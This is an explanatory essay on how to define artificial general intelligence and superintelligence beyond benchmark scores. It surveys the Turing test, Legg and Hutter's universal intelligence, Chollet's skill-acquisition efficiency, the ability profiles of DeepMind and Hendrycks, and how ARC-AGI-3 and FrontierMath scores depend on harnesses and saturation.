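# How to define artificial general intelligence and superintelligence without relying on test scores

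## What an operational definition is and why test scores stopped being enough

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that is at least as capable as people across a wide range of tasks. Superintelligence is AI that is far more capable than people, or organised groups of people, in nearly all domains. Both terms appear in forecasts, contracts and safety policies, but the people who use them disagree about what would count as either. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent. Musser (2026) pointed out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions. Under other definitions, today's systems still lack essential faculties.

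The definition of AGI has financial consequences. Microsoft has the right to use OpenAI's technology first in its products until OpenAI announces that it has reached AGI. Since October 2025 the contract has also required a panel of independent experts to verify any such announcement, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025). The panel will need criteria for judging the claim.

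### Definitions that state what to observe

An operational definition specifies what to observe or measure to decide whether a term applies. "A hot day" becomes operational if we define it as a day above 30 °C in the shade, because people who otherwise disagree can still agree on the temperature.

"Human-level intelligence" is not an operational definition. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that people differ in ability, schooling and access to tools. Nobody has settled which tasks to include, how to combine the results or what resources to allow. The phrase also lacks a human baseline, meaning the people to compare the system with and the conditions they work under. Two observers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same system without either being mistaken.

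The best-known attempt to do better is *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), in which the mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. He argued that answering the question by studying how people use the words would turn it into an opinion poll. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing forecast that in about fifty years computers would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of the right answer after five minutes.

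Turing himself saw that a machine might lose the game because it does something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He thought this objection was strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if some machine does play well. Success was therefore supposed to show a lot even though failure showed little, but in practice success has shown less than he hoped. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 decisively passed the test in 2025, and Scientific American remarked that this barely made the news. By the time a machine could pass for a person in conversation, that was apparently no longer the ability most people cared about.

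A generation before Turing, the psychologist Edwin Boring took a blunter approach. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, Boring (1923) wrote that intelligence "is what the tests test". He offered this narrow definition as a starting point, to be used until observation allowed a broader one. He also gave a case it misses, that of competent army surgeons who scored low.

The starting point was reasonable because of two facts about people. Adults who retake an intelligence test cannot change their scores much, however hard they try. People who do well on one such test also tend to do well on others, which Boring took as a sign of a "common factor" behind many abilities. Neither fact has to hold for AI. Developers can train the next model on whatever the last one got wrong, and a model with a high score in one subject may have a surprisingly low score in a subject that looks similar.

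### Where the two words came from

*Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about arms races, contains the earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence". Gubrud used the term for AI that is at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can take the place of a human mind "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". He added that such systems need not be conscious. His definition combines three criteria (hardware, mental ability and work), and a system may not meet all three at the same time.

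The term caught on by a separate route. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the provisional title "Real AI". Goertzel asked friends for something less provocative, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence" (Goertzel, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, 2011). In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, 2013), Goertzel explained that he saw a problem with the old title because narrow AI is real AI too. Narrow AI means systems that each do one thing, such as filtering spam or reading postcodes. Since those were the only systems around, the new term only had to distinguish other AI from them, which didn't require a threshold. Goertzel also conceded that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general.

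Superintelligence came to mean intelligence beyond AGI. Gubrud had argued that a machine that reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass it, because the machine doesn't tire and a copy of it doesn't need twenty years of education. The researchers around Goertzel also expected AGI to become superintelligence because, as he told Musser, "the human level is an arbitrary point". The distinction has since blurred, and *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, treats the two terms as synonyms. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser also interviewed, treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. He considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models general but barely articulate.

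### How a benchmark runs out

People usually track AI with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. This approach applies Boring's definition to machines. Benchmarks are cheap, and anyone with the tasks can repeat them. But they eventually reach saturation, when the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them.

FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how quickly this can happen, even to a test built to last. Mathematics professors and postdocs wrote most of it for the research group Epoch AI. Each spent some weeks on research in their own field, then turned the result into one problem whose answer a computer can check. At the launch in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, and Epoch suggested that some problems might resist AI for decades, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath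 Tier 4* (2026).

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* (2026). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, compared with 83.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A score of 97.6% would correspond to 40 correct answers on the 41 unpublished problems. Astra also solved the one problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated after a fourteen-month rise in scores.

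A score of 97.6% shows that Astra can solve nearly all the problems on the test, but it gives almost no information about how much more Astra can do. Even a model ten times better could gain at most 2.4 points. Epoch therefore moved on to harder problems. FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, and a model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that Astra scored 3% with a budget of $300 per problem. In the same season, Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, where the best earlier bound was 240. The two scores and the theorem each support a different estimate of how good Astra is at mathematics.

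Replacing outdated tests works well enough for ranking models, but it is a much worse way to define a term. If a contract signed in July 2025 had defined AGI as a score of 90% on the hardest mathematics benchmark then available, that definition would have been met by September 2026, regardless of what else the system could do.

### Why definitions that once agreed now come apart

Part of the explanation is how developers train language models. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous quantity of writing, and each error leads to a small adjustment of the numbers inside the model. Predicting text well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives scores, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

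This second stage works best where scoring is quick and reliable. A computer can check a calculation or run a program, but nobody has a good way to score a business strategy that will take years to play out. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, gives this as one reason why AI has improved faster in mathematics and coding than in other areas, in her published talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (2025). Quick, reliable scoring makes a task easier both to train on and to put in a test, so test scores probably overstate AI systems' ability at other tasks.

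AI ability is jagged, meaning that it is far above human ability in some tasks and below it in others. The term goes back to a 2023 field experiment with management consultants. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recounts that AI substantially improved the consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. This unevenness has persisted through several generations of models. For example, GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's combined mathematics score but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

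Raw percentages are a poor measure of jaggedness, since one test may simply be harder than another for everybody. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose to measure each score against a human baseline. For task $i$, take the model's score $x_i$, subtract the human average $\mu_i$ and divide by the human standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

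$$z_i = \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

They cap $z_i$ at, say, 3 in either direction, so that one extreme result can't outweigh the rest. The jaggedness index $J$ is then the standard deviation of the $z_i$ across tasks. A model that beats people by the same margin on every task gets $J=0$.

In Morris and colleagues' worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on competition mathematics and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, which gives $J=1.50$. For the newer Gemini 3 Pro, $J$ falls to 0.91 because the model improved more on the puzzles than on the mathematics. Two tasks are far too few to establish a trend, and they present the numbers only as an illustration, but the example shows that jaggedness could shrink.

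The effect on definitions is easy to work out. Let $t_i$ be the date at which AI matches people at task $i$. A definition that requires *most* tasks comes true at about the median of these dates, and one that requires *all* tasks comes true at the latest of them. If AI improved evenly, the dates would bunch together and the choice of wording would hardly matter. Toner (2026) makes this point about the way people used to picture progress, as a climb from mouse to chimpanzee to human: on that picture every definition of AGI would come true at roughly the same time. With jagged progress the dates spread out, possibly over many years. Toner notes that serious people announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, again in December 2025 and again in February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away. They may not disagree about a single fact concerning the systems. (Toner would drop the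 word altogether.)

### Four questions to put to a definition

The problems described so far suggest what requirements a definition should meet if it is to replace test scores.

A definition used in safety policy has to rest on something people can observe before the event it should warn of, while there is still time to act. Morris and colleagues call measures of economic impact lagging by definition, since the impact has to happen before anyone can count it.

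A system could pass a test without having the property the test is meant to measure. FrontierMath Tier 4 problems are graded only on the final answer. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that earlier models solved two problems by the mathematician Jay Pantone with valid solutions that relied on numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. The last problem solved was also Pantone's, and he said the model's approach to it was close to his own. Both kinds of solution earn one point. People can also fail a test despite having the skill, as Boring's surgeons did.

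An operational definition should show degrees of capability. A single threshold doesn't show how far a system is below or above it. Turing's game does give a percentage, but its scale naturally ends when judges can no longer tell the machine from a person. That makes it useless for superintelligence, where all the systems being compared may be better than any human.

Outsiders should also be able to check whether a system meets the definition. AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that AI companies have enormous incentives to declare some system to be AGI, so the developer's word isn't enough. FrontierMath shows that a test can be partly independent of the developer. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had exclusive access to 28 of the 48 problems then in Tier 4, with their solutions, while Epoch held back the rest. Epoch could therefore check whether this access gave OpenAI's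 models an unfair advantage. It found no sign of one, as GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't.

But most of the problems have to stay secret so that developers can't train on them, and secrecy keeps other people from checking the answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Epoch corrected or removed 42% of the problems across FrontierMath because of errors. According to QbitAI, Epoch began the audit that led to these changes after OpenAI, a customer with privileged access, found more mistakes than anyone had expected.

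## Definitions by mental ability: matching people or learning as efficiently

Some definitions of AGI that refer to mental ability require a system to do what people can do, while others depend on how efficiently it learns things that nobody prepared it for. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes the same division in how people understand intelligence. Some take it to mean the abilities somebody has now, and others the capacity to gain new ones. The paper illustrates the difference by comparing an adult with a small child, who can do far less but adapts quickly to new situations.

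### Matching the human range

Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, defines AGI as AI that is at least as good as people at nearly everything people do with their minds. The writer Todd argues in *Do we already have AGI?* that the human level is a natural threshold, even though breadth and ability are matters of degree and any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. AI with a narrower range than people remains a tool that makes its users more productive, while AI with the full range could work on its own, which would be more like adding workers to the economy.

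Google DeepMind turned this idea into a scale in *Levels of AGI* (2023). The scale separates how many kinds of task a system can do from how well it does them compared with skilled adults. According to the summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. "Emerging" is the level below Competent, and each level has a narrow and a general version. In the examples reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), the voice assistant Siri is a narrow Competent system and the chess computer Deep Blue is a narrow Virtuoso. The general systems of 2024 were only Emerging AGI, and according to Todd, a 2025 update to the framework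 left them at that level.

Percentiles make the ability side of the scale fairly precise, though the result depends on which people are in the comparison. The breadth side is much vaguer. A general system has to reach its level on most tasks, but the framework has no list of tasks, and when a system's ability varies widely between tasks, its rating can depend on what "most" means. A system at the 99th percentile on 60% of tasks and at the 10th on the rest is a Virtuoso AGI if "most" means more than half, but isn't even a Competent AGI if it means nine tasks in ten. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to treating generality as a yes-or-no property and proposed five degrees of it, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria.

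DeepMind has since proposed a more detailed procedure. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten faculties, including attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). The AI system and a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school would get the same tasks, instructions and tools. The resulting profile would show, for each faculty, what percentage of the sample the system beats. So far this is only a plan, because good tests for several of the faculties, including learning, don't exist yet.

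### Ten abilities and one score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) go further in *A Definition of AGI* by publishing scores. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they borrowed a list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests.

The theory is based on a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. If people who can repeat long lists of digits also tend to be good at repeating long sentences, for example, the two tests probably draw on the same ability. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues use ten broad abilities and make each worth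 10 points out of 100.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated card-sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
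| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out the same shape after a rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; compare two rhythms | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Read, write, calculate and react quickly | 3 | 3 |
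| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Some of the tasks contain a deliberate false premise. One is to describe the strategy that won Napoleon his South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never fought there.

The tasks are descriptions with examples, not a fixed set of questions, so anyone can write new questions of the same kind, put them to a system and grade the answers by hand. This makes it harder for a developer to raise the score by training on the test, and outsiders can check the score without the developer's permission. But graders have to decide what deserves partial credit, so two careful people could reach different totals.

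GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and 19 of those points came from mathematics, reasoning and hearing. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage because neither could keep what it had learned in one session for the next. Users work around this by giving the model all the relevant documents again each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they make a system look more general than it is.

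The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues gives scores for only these two models. Todd expected a later model, GPT-5.4, to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, if it had software that let it act as an agent. He doubted it would reach 100% on every ability, and guessed that even 100% wouldn't be enough for AGI, since some abilities are hard to test.

A deeper worry is that the list comes from factor analysis, which groups abilities by how they vary together among people. GPT-5 has full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, which would be a very strange profile in a person, so there is little reason to expect a human list to divide AI ability in the right places. Burnell and colleagues, who propose their own list of ten faculties, concede that some human faculties probably won't matter for AI and that AI probably has some that people lack. The human list is still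 useful in practice, because a system with a serious weakness in one of these areas probably can't do some jobs that most people can, and the profile shows where to look.

### What an average hides

A total of 57 is an arithmetic mean: add the ten percentages and divide by ten. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root. For $n$ abilities with scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$, the two are

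$$A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad G=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}s_i\Big)^{1/n}.$$

A system that scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth has an arithmetic mean of 90% but a geometric mean of 0%, because the geometric mean multiplies the scores together and a single zero makes the product zero. If the tenth score rises to 10%, the arithmetic mean increases only to 91%, while the geometric mean increases to about 79%.

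Which summary is better depends on whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025) argues in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that it mostly can't, because people's abilities depend on one another and the weakest part of a complicated machine often limits the whole. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They compare a mind to an engine whose worst component limits its power, a comparison that fits badly with adding up points. They also warn that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing the whole profile.

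Fourati's figures show that the geometric mean has its own problem. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should also be zero. Fourati reports 16% because he replaces any zero with one in a million to keep the mean from becoming zero. The result depends heavily on that choice, and would be about 31% with one in a thousand or about 8% with one in a billion.

His preferred measure averages over a range of means, from the arithmetic mean to ones that penalize low scores more heavily than the geometric mean does, and gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. He notes in support that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on a difficult reasoning benchmark, which is closer to 24% than to the arithmetic mean. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different scales need not match.

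The choice of average doesn't affect whether a system counts as AGI under the definition, because each of these averages equals 100% exactly when the system scores 100% on every ability. The choice only changes how far away AGI appears to be. A forecast that extends the line from 27% to 57% and on to 100% therefore depends on the choice of average as much as on anything about AI.

### Intelligence without a human yardstick

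Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would apply to any machine, however unlike a person. After surveying about 70 informal definitions, they defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of that phrase mathematically.

An agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins after a right guess. With fair coins the best policy is to say "one" every time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so it can only do well across many of them by learning. The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$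 is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi .$$

$\mu$ is a single environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself.

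The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simple environments more weight. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An agent that follows this principle will do better on average under this weighting.

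The formula gives sensible results in easy cases. Deep Blue gets a very high reward in chess, but chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue gets little reward anywhere else. A crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher overall, because it can exploit simple patterns in almost every environment.

Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ for a real system, however. To be sure that a program is the shortest description of an environment, we would have to rule out every shorter program, and no general method can tell which of those will eventually stop and which will run forever. $K$ is therefore uncomputable, meaning that no algorithm can calculate it for every environment, even with unlimited time. The sum also includes infinitely many environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) treats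 the formula as a theoretical definition and looks for a testable approximation.

Approximation wouldn't remove every difficulty. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that the length of the shortest program depends on the choice of reference computer (roughly, the programming language), and that this choice can also change how agents rank. It also notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance on the simpler ones almost completely determines an agent's score.

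### Skill corrected for preparation

The AI researcher François Chollet also thinks that unfamiliar tasks reveal intelligence, but he considers a universal scale a mistake. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, even in places where no human ancestor ever lived, but not on the surface of Venus. Human minds are limited in the same way. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but bad at finding the longest one. They can pack shapes in two dimensions and, with difficulty, in three, but not in four. For Chollet, a measure of intelligence is meaningful only for a particular range of tasks, and the range that people care about is the one we know how to assess.

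His main complaint is about measuring skill at all. Developers can obtain almost any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge of it or by training on unlimited examples. A chess program's strength could be evidence of its developers' intelligence and not of its own. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, after correcting for what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how different the final test was from the practice. With slightly simplified notation, the formula is

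$$I=\operatorname*{Avg}_{T}\left[\,\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}p_C\,\frac{G_{T,C}}{P_T+E_{T,C}}\right].$$

The average runs over tasks $T$ in the chosen range. $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and $\omega_T$ is the value we place on solving it. $C$ is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and $p_C$ is its probability. The important part is the fraction:

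- $P_T$, the *priors*, is the share of the solution that was already present in the system before training.
- $E_{T,C}$, the *experience*, is the relevant new information that the system received during training, as a share of the solution.
- $G_{T,C}$, the *generalisation difficulty*, is the share of the solution that the system's starting knowledge and the simplest answer to the training examples leave unexplained. If memorising the examples is enough to pass the test, $G$ is zero and the task earns nothing.

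Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with $G=0.4$. One started with priors of 0.1 and needed experience of 0.2, so its fraction is $0.4/0.3\approx1.33$. The other started with priors of 0.5 and needed experience of 0.4, so its fraction is $0.4/0.9\approx0.44$. An ordinary benchmark would give them the same score, but by Chollet's measure the first system is three times as intelligent.

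*On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 commentary written as a dialogue, suggests that the everyday notion of intelligence probably doesn't reduce to efficient learning, but that efficient learning is surely a sign of it. This seems right. Chollet offers his definition as a useful one and doesn't claim that it is the only true one.

Chollet's formula, like Legg and Hutter's, is uncomputable, because $G$, $P$ and $E$ are all defined through the lengths of shortest programs. It is useful as a guide to building tests. A good test should consist of new tasks, allow little practice and need only knowledge that everyone has. Chollet takes this shared knowledge from developmental psychology: the world contains objects that persist, some of them pursue goals, small numbers can be compared, and things have shapes and positions.

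### A test of learning in unfamiliar games

Chollet published a test along these lines with his paper, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The test was a useful benchmark for about five years, and a harder version followed in March 2025.

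Both versions eventually ran into the problem they were designed to avoid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes a run in which Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's number code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. The foundation concluded that the model's training data probably contained a lot of ARC material. In Chollet's terms, the model's priors had grown, and nobody outside Google could say by how much.

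The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with short video games. Each screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and isn't told what winning means, so it has to try things, work out the rules, guess the goal and then carry out a plan. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nothing happens between moves, so reflexes don't matter. To limit luck, the designers required that random play solve a level less than once in 10,000 tries, except on some easy opening levels. Of the 135 games, 25 are public and the rest are private. The private games are harder and deliberately different, so practice on the public ones should help less.

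The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. ARC-AGI-3 therefore scores the number of actions a player needs on first meeting a game. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on playing these games from images, gives the official score for a completed level as

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right),$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the AI took and $h$ is the human baseline. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level gets zero. Later levels count for more, since they require everything the player has learned so far, and no game can score above 100%.

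To set the baseline, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. The number $h$ is roughly the median among those who finished the level. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, and a typical tester scored well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored about 48% on the public games.

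When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50% on the semi-private set, 55 hidden games used to test commercial models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for two newer models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in the summer. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it.

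### One model, two scores

That software is called a harness. It determines what the model sees, which tools it can use and what it remembers from one request to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two of them. In the standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. The foundation tested both at each of Astra's settings for reasoning effort:

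| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With preserved reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different rows, but the gap is large in every row. The score depends heavily on how much the model reasons before each move with the standard harness, but hardly at all when its reasoning is preserved, presumably because it then doesn't have to work out the game again on every turn.

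OpenAI researchers had found the likely cause of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results in July. The harness used at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model could see its recent moves but not the reasoning behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output.

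The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* presents the difference as a reason to distrust the higher figure, which seems too harsh. The Provider Adapter contains no hints about the games. It gives the model back its own earlier thoughts. Human testers could always remember theirs, so in this respect the model scored 99.9% under conditions closer to those of the human baseline.

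The foundation had good reasons to be suspicious of harnesses, though. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built one after working on a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. Much of the intelligence behind the high score came from the people who wrote the harness. The foundation also wants a single interface to compare companies fairly, and it believes that a real AGI should manage with the standard one. It now publishes both results.

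Tools raise the same issue more strongly. In a third setup, Astra could write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it built separate programs to plan routes, handle combat and predict patrols. The human testers had neither a computer to program nor a notepad. The foundation treats Astra's results in this setup as the performance of the model and its tools together.

A score therefore describes a model and a harness together, and a definition of AGI has to specify which combination it is about. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, because that is what people will use and because companies often don't disclose where the model ends and the rest begins. They admit that this is odd, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. For a safety policy, the whole system is surely the right choice, because a dangerous ability is just as dangerous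 if it depends on a memory setting. But this means a model can cross a threshold months after its release, when somebody writes better software for it. A regulator relying on the standard harness alone would have put Astra about 37 points below the level that the same model reached with a setting OpenAI uses in its own products.

By the foundation's own measure, Astra has passed human parity in how efficiently it learns. With preserved reasoning and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected AI to remain less efficient than people even after it could finish the games. It now reports that this is still true of brute-force methods, but that a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as people do once it understands how a game works.

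But an action count only covers experience gained during the test. Chollet's formula also has priors in the denominator, and a person arrives at the test having seen far less text, code and game footage than a large model was trained on. Outsiders can't tell how many similar games were in the training data for OpenAI's models. The novelty of the private games limits this advantage but doesn't show how large it is. The action count also leaves out thinking, since it includes only moves. Chollet listed computation and energy among the other kinds of efficiency that one might care about, and people were still far cheaper. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while human testers cost about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

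The games are also small, closed worlds with fixed rules and a definite way to win. For this reason the foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. The foundation plans further benchmarks because it regards the gap between AI and people as something that keeps changing. This is reasonable for research, but it leaves the definition without a fixed point at which a system counts as AGI. "Any skill a person can acquire" covers far more than any set of games, and each new version of the benchmark tests another part of it.

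### Whether people are general either

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) want to keep the emphasis on learning but drop generality. Their co-author Yann LeCun is a pioneer of neural networks and a longstanding critic of the term AGI. They argue that people call themselves general only because they judge generality by the things people can do, which is circular. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player in history, but he is good only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that beats him easily. People fail to notice most of what they can't do because those tasks never come up in their lives.

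They also argue that generality is a bad aim. Any system has limited energy and memory, and spreading these over every possible task leaves almost nothing for each one. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so a method that beats others on some problems must do worse on the rest. A system that has to both predict how proteins fold and fold laundry will probably do worse at each task than a specialist.

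One proposal replaces AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, meaning AI that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks beyond human ability. This definition measures AI by how quickly it learns new skills, which avoids the endless list of tasks that a definition based on performance seems to need.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already replied to an earlier version of the argument, and Elon Musk agreed with him. Hassabis said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that a brain can't do everything at once, but given enough time, memory and data, it could in principle learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and real people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

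They are right about the fraction, but it matters less than they suggest, and Chollet's paper contains a better reply than Hassabis's. The "no free lunch" theorem concerns an average over all possible problems, weighted equally, and nearly all of those are patternless problems that never arise in our universe. "General" can mean covering a broad range of the tasks that do arise, as a general hospital treats most illnesses but not every conceivable one. Goldfeder and colleagues reject this usage as a contradiction in terms, but that dispute is mainly about what the word "general" means.

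Their case for specialists is harder to assess. Astra, a general-purpose model, scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which is at least some evidence against the view that breadth reduces performance. The scores don't refute that view, since nobody has compared Astra with a specialist built on the same budget. Goldfeder and colleagues also treat a general model that sends different questions to different internal parts as specialised, which makes it difficult to say what evidence would count against them.

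A definition based on speed of adaptation instead of generality still needs a list of tasks. A system might learn new board games in minutes and never learn to run a restaurant, so measuring its overall speed requires deciding how much each task should count. Goldfeder and colleagues rule out pointless tasks by requiring that tasks have "utility", but they don't define the word. They mention economic value as one possible meaning. Speed also needs a unit, which could be hours, examples, actions or dollars, and Astra's results show that the ranking of AI and people can change with the unit.

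## Definitions by economic work

Any definition that covers many tasks must specify how much each one counts. Goldfeder and colleagues mentioned economic value as one possible measure, and the best-known definition of AGI uses it. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

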